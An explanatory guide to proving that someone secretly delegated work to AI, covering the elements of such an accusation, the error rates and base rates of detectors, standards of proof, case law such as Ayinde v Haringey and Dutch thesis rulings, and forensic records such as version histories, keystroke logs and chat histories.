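# How to prove that work was secretly delegated to AI

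## What an accusation of hidden AI use has to prove

Covert AI delegation means having an AI do all or part of a piece of work and presenting the result as one's own when the rules forbid such use of AI or require disclosing it. The work may be a student essay, a legal brief, an expert report or an article that a client has paid for. The AI is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to a written request. Disputes over such work are hard to settle because a finished document does not show how it was written. The accuser has to work that out from traces in the text, from records such as drafts and logs, or from the author's answers to questions.

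Take one accusation. A postgraduate student hands in an essay, and Turnitin, a program that universities use to check submitted work, indicates that much of it came from an AI. The university also alleges hallucinated references, citations that an AI made up. The student denies using AI, says that the references probably went wrong because there were so many sources to record, and produces the correct sources along with earlier versions of the essay. The dispute is a real one, from OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a set of case summaries by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales. The university's accusation has four elements:

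1. An AI produced the essay, or an identifiable part of it.
2. This student used the AI, or knew that someone else had.
3. A rule, contract or duty forbade that use or required the student to disclose it.
4. The student did not disclose it.

The Turnitin result and the bad references bear on the first element, but not on what the course allowed. The second element is easy to prove when a student works alone, because if an AI wrote the essay, the student almost certainly asked it to. It is harder to prove against a barrister who signs a brief that a junior drafted, or a consultancy that buys a chapter from a freelancer, because either may not know that an AI wrote the text. The evidence for the third element is in a document, such as an assessment brief or a contract, and the accuser should be able to point to the relevant sentence. The fourth usually depends on what the person wrote on a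 declaration form.

The accuser must prove all of this. OIA's *Casework note* on AI complaints places the burden of proof on the university, so the student does not have to disprove anything. Under the note, the university should also tell the student in writing which assessment rule they may have breached and why it thinks so. The standard of proof, which is how firmly the university must prove its case, varies between tribunals.

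Rulebooks often combine the elements. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) guidance for schools and colleges that enter candidates with UK exam boards, defines AI misuse as using AI tools without appropriate acknowledgement and submitting work that is not one's own. Its examples include "incomplete or poor acknowledgement", so a candidate who discloses only part of their AI use can still be guilty of misuse.

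### Resemblance, origin and breach

"This text resembles AI output", "an AI generated this text" and "this person broke the rule" are different claims, but people move from one to the next without noticing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a mathematical essay on AI detection, separates four claims, which concern the text's statistical resemblance to AI output, the kind of source that produced it, what a particular person did, and whether that person broke the rules. None follows logically from the one before, so each step needs further evidence or a further assumption.

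An AI-text detector scores how closely a finished text's style resembles AI output. Schnell accepts that a detector's score can also be evidence of the text's source, depending on what the detector was trained and tested to distinguish. But style alone cannot establish who used AI or whether that use broke a rule. Some people's own writing resembles AI output, and a patient editor can revise AI text until it looks ordinary. Steptoe, a US law firm, therefore advises universities to treat a detector's flag as a lead to follow up with the student.

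Whether a student wrote an essay is also a separate question from whether they broke a rule. Schnell points out that a student can clearly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, while another can run an approved grammar tool over every line without breaking any rule.

### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The court dismissed the", it might give "appeal" 45 per cent, "case" 20 per cent and "claim" 15 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of others (the figures are invented). The software picks one token, commonly by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Because of the random draw, the same request can yield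 two different essays, so an accuser cannot expect to reproduce the suspect text by typing in the assignment question. The model tends to produce probable wording, which many detectors look for. The calculation does not check whether a cited article exists, so the model can combine a plausible surname, title and year into a reference to one that was never written. Even a chatbot with a search tool can get these details wrong. JCQ warns teachers that chatbots produce "statistically likely" responses and sometimes give fake references.

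A model learns its probabilities from a vast quantity of text, much of it written by people, so a sentence that it is likely to produce is often one that a person might well write. Resemblance to a model's output is therefore not proof. According to Schnell, the words alone could establish their source with certainty only if a human writer had no chance of producing them, and to say that of ordinary prose is "an audacious claim". Wording can still be strong evidence.

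### From spelling correction to full generation

"Used AI" can mean anything from correcting spelling with software to handing in a complete generated text unchanged. In between are grammar suggestions, translation, a reworded paragraph, an outline, and a first draft that the person then rewrites. Some cases don't fit on this scale. Schnell describes a writer who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rebuilds every paragraph, and also the reverse, where the model supplies the ideas and the person supplies the language. In the reverse case, there may be no machine wording to find. A chatbot proposed structures and generated portions of the early drafts for Schnell's own essay, and Schnell later rewrote most sections.

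"AI-written" can mean that some machine-produced words survive in the final text, or that most of the words are a machine's. It can also mean that a model produced the first draft or the main argument, or that the person could not have done the work without one. The same document may meet one of these definitions but not another. A detector's developers choose a definition when they label their training texts "AI" and "human", and a university may have based its rules on a different one. In that case, the detector can be very accurate by its developers' definition and still not show whether someone broke the university's rules.

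Headline figures are vague in the same way. RTL Nieuws, a Dutch news service, found that a chatbot had written nearly 60 per cent of the past year's master's theses "in part or in full", according to Cursor's *RTL* (2026). That figure does not distinguish a thesis with a few generated passages from one that is mostly machine text.

A vague finding against one person does more harm. Another OIA case summary concerns a university panel's decision against an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. The university said the student had admitted in a viva (an oral examination on the submitted work) to using AI to translate and paraphrase. But the transcript showed that the student, whose first language was not English, had used Google to look up synonyms. The university also could not identify the evidence behind the panel's view that the student's use of AI was extensive enough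 to be misconduct. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and recommended that the university reconsider the AI allegation. One of its reasons was that a student who does not know what the panel relied on cannot appeal effectively.

Two Dutch rulings from the summer of 2026 depended on how students had used ChatGPT on their bibliographies, which in both cases contained hallucinated entries. A Groningen student had asked it to reorganise an existing list and could produce an earlier version without the errors, while a Rotterdam student had let it compile the lists. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, cleared the Groningen student of fraud and ruled against the Rotterdam student, as Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* reports. In the Groningen case, decided on 12 August, the court held that the university should have had doubts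 about calling the errors fraud, according to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026).

A usable finding therefore has to identify the passages involved and what the tool did to them. The OIA's casework note similarly advises universities to consider whether all or only part of a submission is AI-generated, and to set out which aspect of the work raised the suspicion.

### When the dispute is about permission

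Often nobody disputes that the person used AI. In a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, 94 per cent said they used generative AI to help with assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*). The poll also asked which uses students thought acceptable.

| Use of generative AI for assessed work | Had done it | Thought it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
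| Having concepts explained | 61% | 58% |
| Structuring one's thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text and editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text and editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Putting generated text straight into the work | 12% | 15% |

The last row matters most for judging intent. About one student in seven thinks it acceptable to paste in generated text, so a student who did it may sincerely say they saw nothing wrong. The figures are self-reported, and students may well understate uses that could get them into trouble.

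Institutions have mostly stopped banning AI tools outright. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) coded 55 policy documents, most of them from universities and nearly half from the UK. Four prohibited AI by default, 24 permitted it within limits and 14 left the decision to individual staff or programmes. Ansari chose the sample for variety, so the counts do not describe universities at large. Where each module sets its own limits, the third element needs proof every time, because the same use of a tool can be acceptable in one course and misconduct in another. After Turnitin flagged one student's coursework, the student told their university that they had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and believed the rules permitted it because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the university did not seriously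 address this point in its response to the appeal.

Where a rule permits AI on condition of disclosure, the case may rest entirely on the fourth element. The Rotterdam programme let students use AI only if they handed in a declaration listing their prompts and what they had taken from the answers. The student in the Council of State case had submitted none for one assignment and an incomplete one for another. JCQ asks for comparable detail: the name of the tool, the date, a saved copy of the questions and the output, and a short explanation of how the candidate used them. A bare mention of "ChatGPT" will not do. (Full acknowledgement protects the candidate from a misconduct charge, but it earns no marks for what the AI did.)

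Many people do not declare their AI use. Ansari cites a small survey of 94 law students in Brazil in which 71 per cent said they do not indicate when they have used AI. Yet Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), drawing on the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that the system increasingly relies on declarations, vivas and admissions.

### Direct and circumstantial evidence

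An admission is direct evidence of AI use, because a decision-maker who believes it doesn't need to infer anything further. The same is true of a log that shows a chatbot generating the disputed paragraphs for the person who submitted them. Circumstantial evidence, such as a detector score, an invented source or a sudden change of style, requires the decision-maker to infer that AI was used.

Direct evidence leaves little to dispute, as one OIA case shows. Examiners called a student to a viva over concerns about a dissertation, and the student told them that AI had helped to write it. That admission proved the first two elements. The university's AI policy established the third, and the declaration form, on which the student had not acknowledged any AI use, established the fourth. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty, but the complaint failed.

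Most contested cases lack such clear evidence. Steptoe describes *Yang v. Neprash*, in which a University of Minnesota professor inferred AI use because a doctoral student's exam answers did not match his earlier writing and contained ideas that the class had not covered. In a third Dutch case from 2026, a Maastricht student denied using AI at all. Her literature reviews contained wrong years, titles, page numbers and journal names, which she blamed on a poor internet connection, incomplete notes and dyslexia. She gave the court her notes to show where the errors had come from, but the judge could not find the errors in them. Erasmus Magazine reports that the judge decided fraud was the best explanation, though no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

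Circumstantial evidence can be strong, depending on whether the innocent explanations hold up when checked. In the Maastricht case, the student's own explanation did not. Direct evidence is only as reliable as the record of it, as the "admission" about Google synonyms showed.

### Error rates and the base rate

Any test that sorts texts into "AI" and "human" makes two kinds of mistakes. Schnell illustrates both with numbers for an imaginary detector. Suppose 10,000 students each submit an essay, and an AI wrote 100 of the essays.

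- The **false negative rate** is the share of AI-written texts that the test misses. If the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and passes the other 5, its false negative rate is 5 per cent.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of human-written texts that the test wrongly flags. If it flags 495 of the 9,900 human essays, that rate is also 5 per cent.
- The **base rate** is the share of works in the group that an AI wrote, before anyone examines a particular one. Here it is 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent.

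The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written depends partly on how many of the essays checked are AI-written, so a false positive rate of 5 per cent does not by itself make that chance 95 per cent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the human ones. It flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has about a 16 per cent chance of being AI-written. If half of the 10,000 essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and the chance would be 95 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers.

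The base rate is usually the hardest of the three to find, and it depends on what the accuser alleges. If the allegation is any use of AI, the UK survey's 94 per cent suggests a very high base rate. Only 12 per cent of the same students said they had ever pasted generated text straight into their work. Even that figure is a share of students, not essays, so someone who did it once in three years counts the same as someone who does it every week.

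## Choosing the standard of proof: civil, criminal and in between

An essay with invented references can be enough evidence for a university panel to find against a student but far too little for a criminal court, because the two apply different standards of proof. Four standards cover nearly all the proceedings in which hidden AI use is likely to come up.

Americans call the ordinary civil standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. Mr Justice Denning gave the usual English definition in *Miller v Minister of Pensions* (1947). The party with the burden of proof, here the accuser, wins if the tribunal thinks its case more probable than not, and loses if the probabilities are equal.

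Clear and convincing evidence is a higher, mainly American standard. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required it before a state could confine someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, because it thought the ordinary civil standard too weak for such a loss of liberty. In *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), a dispute over river water, the Court took it to mean that the claim must be highly probable.

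The criminal standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires it for every element of a crime, and English judges now usually tell juries that they must be sure of guilt. The standard does not require certainty, and Denning explained in *Miller* that a remote possibility of innocence does not prevent a conviction.

Sports tribunals use a standard called comfortable satisfaction. The World Anti-Doping Code places it above the balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt, and panels must consider how serious the allegation is. FIDE, the international chess federation, applies it to players accused of secretly consulting a chess program, which is about the closest equivalent in sport to secretly delegating work to AI.

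### Which standard applies where

| Proceeding | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| University discipline | Usually balance of probabilities | Usually preponderance; clear and convincing at some universities |
| Dismissal | Reasonable belief after a reasonable investigation | Often none, because most employment is at will |
| Breach of contract | Balance of probabilities | Preponderance |
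| Professional discipline of lawyers | Balance of probabilities | Clear and convincing in most states |
| Civil fraud | Balance of probabilities | Clear and convincing in many states; preponderance for some federal claims |
| Contempt of court | Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing for civil contempt; beyond reasonable doubt for criminal contempt |
| Criminal fraud | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |

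Unfair dismissal is an exception, because an English employer can defend the claim without proving that the misconduct happened. Under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), the employer has to show that it genuinely believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation. A company can therefore fairly dismiss a copywriter for secretly using a chatbot even if the copywriter never used one. If the copywriter sues for notice pay instead, the claim is for breach of contract, and the employer must prove on the balance of probabilities that the misconduct took place.

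The tribunals that discipline English barristers and solicitors applied the criminal standard until 2019, when both moved to the civil standard, which gives lawyers less protection. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) used the civil standard in its first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings.

An accuser can sometimes choose which claim to bring. A client who paid for a human-written article and suspects that a chatbot produced it can sue for breach of contract, and needs to prove only that an AI probably wrote the article and that the contract forbade this. To win a fraud claim, the client must also prove that the writer lied about how the article was written, or at least gave an assurance without caring whether it was true. In England, fraud is harder to prove because of this extra element, though the standard of proof is the same for both claims. Many American states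 also apply a higher standard to fraud.

### Does a graver charge need stronger proof?

English judges used to say that the more serious the allegation, the stronger the evidence had to be. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ended that practice in *Re B* (2008), a child protection case in which the trial judge could not decide whether a man had sexually abused his stepdaughter. The Lords held that there is only one civil standard of proof, and that it does not change with the seriousness of the allegation or of the consequences. Canada's Supreme Court reached the same view later that year in *F.H. v. McDougall*.

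How likely the alleged event was to begin with does matter, but that is separate from how serious it is. Baroness Hale's example in *Re B* was an animal seen in Regent's Park, which contains London Zoo. An animal on the grass where people walk their dogs is more likely to be a dog than a lion, but one beside the lions' enclosure when the door is open may well be a lion.

The distinction usually helps the accuser in AI cases. A misconduct finding can end a student's career, but that does not make rule-breaking any less likely, and students' survey answers suggest that pasting in generated text is not rare. Few barristers deliberately deceive a judge, however, so a court can properly treat that charge as unlikely at the outset.

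Australian law gives the seriousness of an allegation a larger role. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a husband alleged adultery, which was then a ground for divorce and a serious slur. Justice Dixon said that a court must actually be persuaded that the event occurred. He said that the seriousness of the allegation, its inherent unlikelihood and the consequences of the finding all affect whether the court should be persuaded, and he warned against relying on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". Australia's Evidence Act 1995 now requires federal courts to take the seriousness of the allegation into account.

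The High Court of Australia confirmed in *Neat Holdings v Karajan Holdings* (1992) that the test remains the balance of probabilities, even for fraud, so *Briginshaw* did not create a third standard. Australian and English law probably differ little in practice, since the gravest accusations are often also unlikely. The difference would be greatest where a charge is both ruinous and common, as student AI use may well be. An Australian court could ask for better evidence because of the consequences for the student, whereas an English court should not.

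### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Neither answer explains why the line should fall at 50 per cent, or anywhere else. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan set out one way to decide, by comparing the harm done by each kind of mistake.

Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the accusation is true. Let C1 be the cost of a wrongful finding and C2 the cost of a missed one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A finding against the person is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. A decision to clear the person is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C2. Finding against the person is the less costly choice when

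(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and dividing by C1 + C2 gives the threshold:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the civil standard. If a wrongful finding is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Ten to one is also the ratio in William Blackstone's eighteenth-century maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, although his ratio refers to numbers of people rather than to how bad each mistake is.

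Suppose a university has 100 cases, each with a 60 per cent chance that the student broke the rule. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it punishes all 100 students, about 40 of them wrongly, while with a threshold of 91 per cent, it clears all 100, about 60 of them wrongly. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lower threshold is better because it leads to fewer mistakes. If wrongly punishing a student is ten times as bad as wrongly clearing one, the higher threshold is better, because 40 wrongful punishments are as bad as 400 wrongful clearances, and clearing everyone produces only about 60.

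The formula can also be used to work out how someone weighs the two errors from the threshold they choose. Someone who would convict only when at least 95 per cent sure of guilt is treating a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a missed one, and a threshold of 75 per cent implies a ratio of three to one.

The hard part is judging how much harm each kind of error does. A student wrongly found guilty may lose a degree, a visa or a career. Missing a real case is unfair to students who did their own work, and if the course trains nurses or engineers it may put an unqualified person in charge of someone's safety. Making a student resubmit an essay does far less harm than expulsion, so by this reasoning expulsion should need stronger proof. *Re B* does not allow courts to adjust the civil standard in this way, but a university can write a higher standard for expulsion into its own rules.

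### The objection that proof is not a number

Many judges would refuse to assign a probability to a past event. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a dispute about the cause of a fire at a recycling centre, England's Court of Appeal said that one cannot properly speak of a 25 per cent chance that something happened, because it either happened or did not, and the judge has to be persuaded that it did.

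The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the objection its best-known example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and no tickets show who did. The chance that any one spectator didn't pay is 50.1 per cent. If a probability above 50 per cent were enough, the organiser should win a claim against every spectator, including the 499 who paid, yet hardly anyone thinks a court should allow that. Hidden AI use raises the same problem. If 94 per cent of students use AI for assessed work, a panel could find "some AI use" against any student without reading the essay.

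Defenders of the formula can reply that its purpose is to decide how high the standard of proof should be, which doesn't require calculating p precisely. A tribunal that finds something "more probable than not" is already comparing probabilities. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein polled fellow trial judges in New York, and those who gave figures put clear and convincing evidence at roughly 60 to 75 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 76 to 95 per cent.

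The rodeo example needs a further answer, because the probability there is not in doubt. The usual answer is that, besides a high probability, there must be evidence about the particular person accused, and the accuser must not have ignored obvious ways of finding out more. That seems right to me as a rule for misconduct panels, whether or not it holds in theory.

 A survey figure about students in general fails that test, and so does a detector score that nobody followed up by asking for drafts.

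### What a reviewing court asks

In England, a student who loses before a university panel may seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the university acted lawfully. The judge asks whether the university followed a fair procedure and its own rules, and whether its decision was rational, meaning that a reasonable panel could have reached it on the same material. The judge will not usually decide whether an AI wrote the essay.

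American courts often ask whether substantial evidence supported the decision. Despite its name, substantial evidence can be less than a preponderance. The Supreme Court defined it in *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938) as relevant evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Some state courts ask instead whether the decision was arbitrary or had a rational basis. Yang in Minnesota and Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, sought limited review of this kind.

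Courts show restraint because university rules give the job of finding the facts to the panel, which questioned the student and can judge academic work. A court that started afresh would be repeating the panel's work with less knowledge of the subject.

A court reviewing a university's decision can uphold a finding that the judge doubts, if a reasonable panel could have made it. It can also overturn a finding that is probably correct if the panel gave no reasons or withheld evidence from the student. The university then normally has to decide again. Neither result is a ruling on who wrote the essay, although headlines often present it as one.

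### *Ayinde v Haringey*: suspected AI use without an admission

The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is the leading English judgment on fake legal authorities. Frederick Ayinde had sued Haringey council for failing to provide interim accommodation while it reviewed a decision about his housing. Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, drafted and signed the grounds of claim, which cited five cases that do not exist. She denied using AI. One of the fake cases, *El Gendi*, had the citation number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The grounds also described the council's power to provide accommodation as a duty.

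The council's solicitor wrote that the cases could not be found. In an email that Forey drafted, her side called the problems "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. At a hearing in April 2025, she told Mr Justice Ritchie that she kept a box of copied cases and a list summarising them, and had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from the list. He rejected this explanation because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist.

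Ritchie said he was "not in a position to determine whether she did use AI". He did not need to, because he found that Forey had included the cases without caring whether they existed, and said he was sure that this was improper and unreasonable. He was unsure whether she had been negligent, because that depended partly on whether she had taken the text from an AI without checking it. He ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

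Two senior judges then considered whether to take the matter further. They noted the American spelling "emphasized" in the grounds, where Forey's correspondence used the English spelling, and the "somewhat formulaic style of the prose". They put more weight on her failure to explain where the fake cases came from. She said that her list came from various websites, but nobody suggested that the fake cases had ever appeared on them, and her solicitors' internet search found the cases only in Ritchie's judgment and reports about it. She had deleted the list after the April hearing on a senior colleague's advice. In a second witness statement, she said that she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges had no evidence that the fake cases came from such summaries, and her lawyers did not directly argue that they had.

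The judges saw two remaining possibilities. Either Forey had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used AI and her signed denial was untrue. Each would be a contempt of court, so the judges did not have to choose.

Arguments by elimination need care. In *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds* (1985), about a ship that sank in calm water, the House of Lords held that a judge should not accept an improbable cause merely because the alternatives seem even less likely. The *Ayinde* argument depends on ruling out the innocent use of search summaries. If the summaries were the source, Forey's denial could have been honest. Carelessness alone is not contempt, which requires that the person know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true.

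The judges could leave that gap because they were applying only a preliminary test. A court first asks whether a contempt *may* have been committed, and then whether it should start proceedings. They held that the case passed the first stage. At a full contempt hearing, the other side would have had to exclude the innocent explanation beyond reasonable doubt, and Forey would not have had to prove it.

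They decided against proceedings for five reasons:

- Summary contempt proceedings were a poor way to settle the disputed facts.
- There were questions about the people who had trained and supervised Forey, which a case against her alone could not answer.
- She had already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator.
- She was extremely junior, apparently working beyond her competence and in difficult circumstances.
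- The judges' main concern was that lawyers should understand the consequences of using AI for research without checking it.

They added that their leniency was not a precedent, and referred her to the regulator again.

The companion case, *Al-Haroun*, reached the opposite result on contempt, even though the AI use was admitted. A solicitor had filed a witness statement relying on legal research by his own client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, so the threshold for contempt was not met. Contempt therefore depends on what the lawyer knew, and proof of AI use is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

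The criminal standard can also stop a case before it begins. In *Olsen* (2025), as summarised in *Ayinde*, two people representing themselves relied on a fake case summary. Mr Justice Kerr "somewhat reluctantly" decided not to issue a contempt summons, because he doubted that any judge could be sure the pair knew it was fake.

BTAS (2026), the service that runs disciplinary tribunals for barristers, lists no disciplinary finding against Forey in its results for April to August or its hearings for September to November 2026. The lists do not show whether an investigation is still open.

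The judgment did affect solicitors' regulation. In July 2026, after the High Court called for regulators to do more, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal decided the case of Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer who was defending himself against an unrelated charge. His written defence contained misleading quotations and citations. He then admitted by email that he had used AI, but the email contained further errors, and four days later he accepted that AI had drafted it too. The tribunal struck him off both for the AI material and for the original charge, which arose from a criminal conviction for employing someone with no right to work. Because he admitted using AI, the case offers no guidance on how to infer its use.

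### Criminal convictions

No criminal conviction based on inferred AI authorship appears to have been reported by early December 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 UK entries, some confirmed and others only suspected or disputed. Its breakdown by court includes employment tribunals, tax and immigration tribunals and the High Court, but no Crown Court or magistrates' court. The tracker collects false citations, not prosecutions, so it is only modest evidence that no such conviction has been reported.

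In the serious cases abroad, too, the lawyers admitted using AI. *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that New Mexico's Supreme Court held a lawyer in direct contempt and fined him $5,000 over an appeal brief containing testimony from invented witnesses. He had acknowledged preparing it with ChatGPT. A Toronto lawyer first denied using ChatGPT, then blamed her staff, and finally admitted preparing the document herself. *‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026) reports that a disciplinary tribunal suspended her for six months and was more troubled by the lies than by the fake cases. Contempt proceedings against her were still pending in July 2026.

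One reason for the lack of convictions is that using AI is not in itself a crime. To prove fraud in England, a prosecutor must show that the defendant dishonestly made a false representation, intending to gain by it or to cause someone a loss. In the worst cases, putting false material before a court is perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The *Ayinde* judges knew of one barrister who had gone to prison for that offence over a fake authority, in a case that did not involve AI. A prosecutor who can prove that a defendant knew a document was false may not need to prove whether AI wrote it.

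## Collecting records of how the work was made and questioning its author

The *Ayinde* judges had to reason by elimination partly because Sarah Forey had deleted the list from which she said she took a fake case. Records made during the work can settle such a dispute more directly, and can also clear the accused. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a law student accused over an appellate brief she had spent eight weeks on. She had kept extensive documentation, along with her instructor's feedback, and won a complete dismissal.

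An accuser should also ask for records before arranging an interview, because browsers discard old history, IT departments clear their logs, and users delete chats. An accused person should save everything immediately, including anything that looks bad, because a later deletion is hard to explain.

### Version history

Google Docs saves changes as a person types, with the time and the account that made them. Microsoft Word keeps earlier versions of files stored in Microsoft's online services, but a file saved only on a laptop may have no history. Replay tools such as Draftback, a browser extension for Google Docs, play back the edits in order, which shows whether text was typed a few letters at a time or pasted in all at once.

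The student or employee normally controls the file. A teacher who can only view a Google document cannot open its history, so the student has to grant editing access. Sending a copy won't work because the copy starts a new history. Once access is granted, both sides should avoid editing the original and make a screen recording of the replay of its history.

A large paste is suspicious, but the same jump in the text appears when someone drafts in another program, dictates, works offline or pastes in their own notes. Total working time, such as the 52 minutes in *Harris v. Adams*, a Massachusetts school case, can mislead for the same reason. The accuser should ask where the text was before the paste and ask to see that file, since notes and dictation apps often keep their own histories. A person can also retype a chatbot's answer by hand, so an ordinary-looking history does not prove human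 authorship.

### Keystroke logs

A keystroke log records each key press and its timing, often to the millisecond. Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* that software has to collect this data during the writing, because nobody can extract it from a finished document. Logs therefore exist mainly where an exam platform or a special editor was running. The institution or its supplier holds them, and an accused student should ask for the raw log as well as any score calculated from it.

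Keystroke analysis is based on the idea that people who are composing stop to plan and go back to revise, while people who are copying type steadily from start to finish. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, collected 500 essays that online workers had composed and paid other workers to retype them. The composers paused for 1.6 seconds on average and the copyists for 0.75. Composers also made about 33 insertions and deleted 115 words per essay, while copyists made 4 insertions and deleted 17 words. A program trained on 70 per cent of the essays misclassified 3 of the remaining 300, though the paper is inconsistent about whether one or two of those three were genuine. The misclassified genuine writers had made hardly any insertions, so a fluent writer who plans each sentence before typing it can look like a copyist.

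Other studies have produced weaker results. An earlier experiment with 36 people, summarised by Crossley and colleagues, distinguished short emails from a copied fable with 78 per cent accuracy. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024), an overview of exam security, cites accuracy above 95 per cent in a controlled experiment and above 90 per cent in large-scale tests. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) used data from 4,971 writers and reported an AUC of 0.83, which means the method would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of composed and copied texts 83 per cent of the time. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company in this field.

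AI text is harder to detect from typing records when people paraphrase it than when they retype it. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, had 34 people answer questions unaided and then retype ChatGPT's answers, while another 90 answered unaided and then paraphrased a chatbot's answers. For retyping, one program's two error rates were 4 and 12 per cent, but the paper defines its terms inconsistently, so it is unclear which is the false positive rate. For paraphrasing, the best program misclassified about 17 per cent of each kind of answer, unaided and assisted. Programs also performed badly on groups they had not been trained on. One trained on two other collections of typing put nearly all of these participants' answers in the same class, whether or not they had used ChatGPT.

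Even an accurate program can show only that text was copied, not that AI wrote it. In *Detecting Contract Cheating Using Learning Analytics*, Trezise and colleagues (2019) asked 62 people to write an essay, retype it, and then retype an essay by someone else. Their analysis distinguished the original writing from both kinds of retyping. A student who writes a draft on paper and types it up could therefore look like one copying from a chatbot.

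Pasting is easier to spot. Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, checked 928 online research participants for pasted text and for answers with too few keystrokes for their length. After comparing the flagged answers with the keystrokes by hand, they concluded that about 9 per cent of participants had used AI or outsourced the answer in some other way, but they could not tell which from the keystrokes.

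Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested whether timing data could distinguish wholesale pasting from real writing. The real writing came from 1,447 sessions in which people could accept suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. No public data on wholesale pasting existed, so they simulated 400 sessions in which at least 90 per cent of the text was pasted, followed by light editing. Their program mistook only one real session for a simulated one. A simple rule that flagged any session with a burst of more than 511 characters caught 97 per cent of the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of the real ones.

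Those error rates may not hold for coursework, because the real sessions were short tasks in an experimental editor, where few people would have had reason to draft elsewhere. The program was also poor at separating people who accepted many AI suggestions from people who accepted few or none. Writers kept 93 per cent of the characters the AI inserted, but the insertions were small, so someone could build much of an essay from them without triggering a flag. Davalos and Zhang conclude that a flag can start a conversation but "cannot substantiate an integrity finding".

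### File properties, browser history and network logs

A Word file stores the name of the account that created it, the name of the last person to save it, the dates of both, and the total editing time in minutes. Anyone who receives the original file can read these properties, but a PDF usually contains fewer of them. Saving the file changes some of the values, so it is safer to keep one copy untouched and examine another.

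Most oddities in these properties have ordinary explanations. A long report may show four minutes of editing time because the author pasted a finished draft into a company template, and a document left open overnight can gain hours in which nobody worked. An unfamiliar name may belong to the template's designer or a laptop's previous owner. The properties are more useful for testing a specific claim, such as a student's statement that they began the file in March.

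Browser history lists the pages someone visited and when. Chrome keeps about 90 days of it on the device, so the user should export it early. A university normally needs a student's consent to look at it, whereas an employer can often examine its own machines if its policies and privacy law allow. Browser history can also help the accused by showing that they found and opened the sources they later cited.

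Network logs belong to whoever runs the network. They typically show that a device contacted ChatGPT's servers at a certain time, but encryption hides what the user asked. The student may have been working on another course or asking a permitted question, and an open browser tab can contact the servers by itself. A log with no visits also proves little, because a student can use a phone on mobile data.

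### Chat histories

A chat history contains the user's requests, the chatbot's replies and usually their dates. The user can open, export or delete it. A full export, or a joint inspection of the live account, is better evidence than screenshots, which are easy to crop or edit. The provider may hold a copy, but not for long after the user deletes it. OpenAI's general policy has been to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

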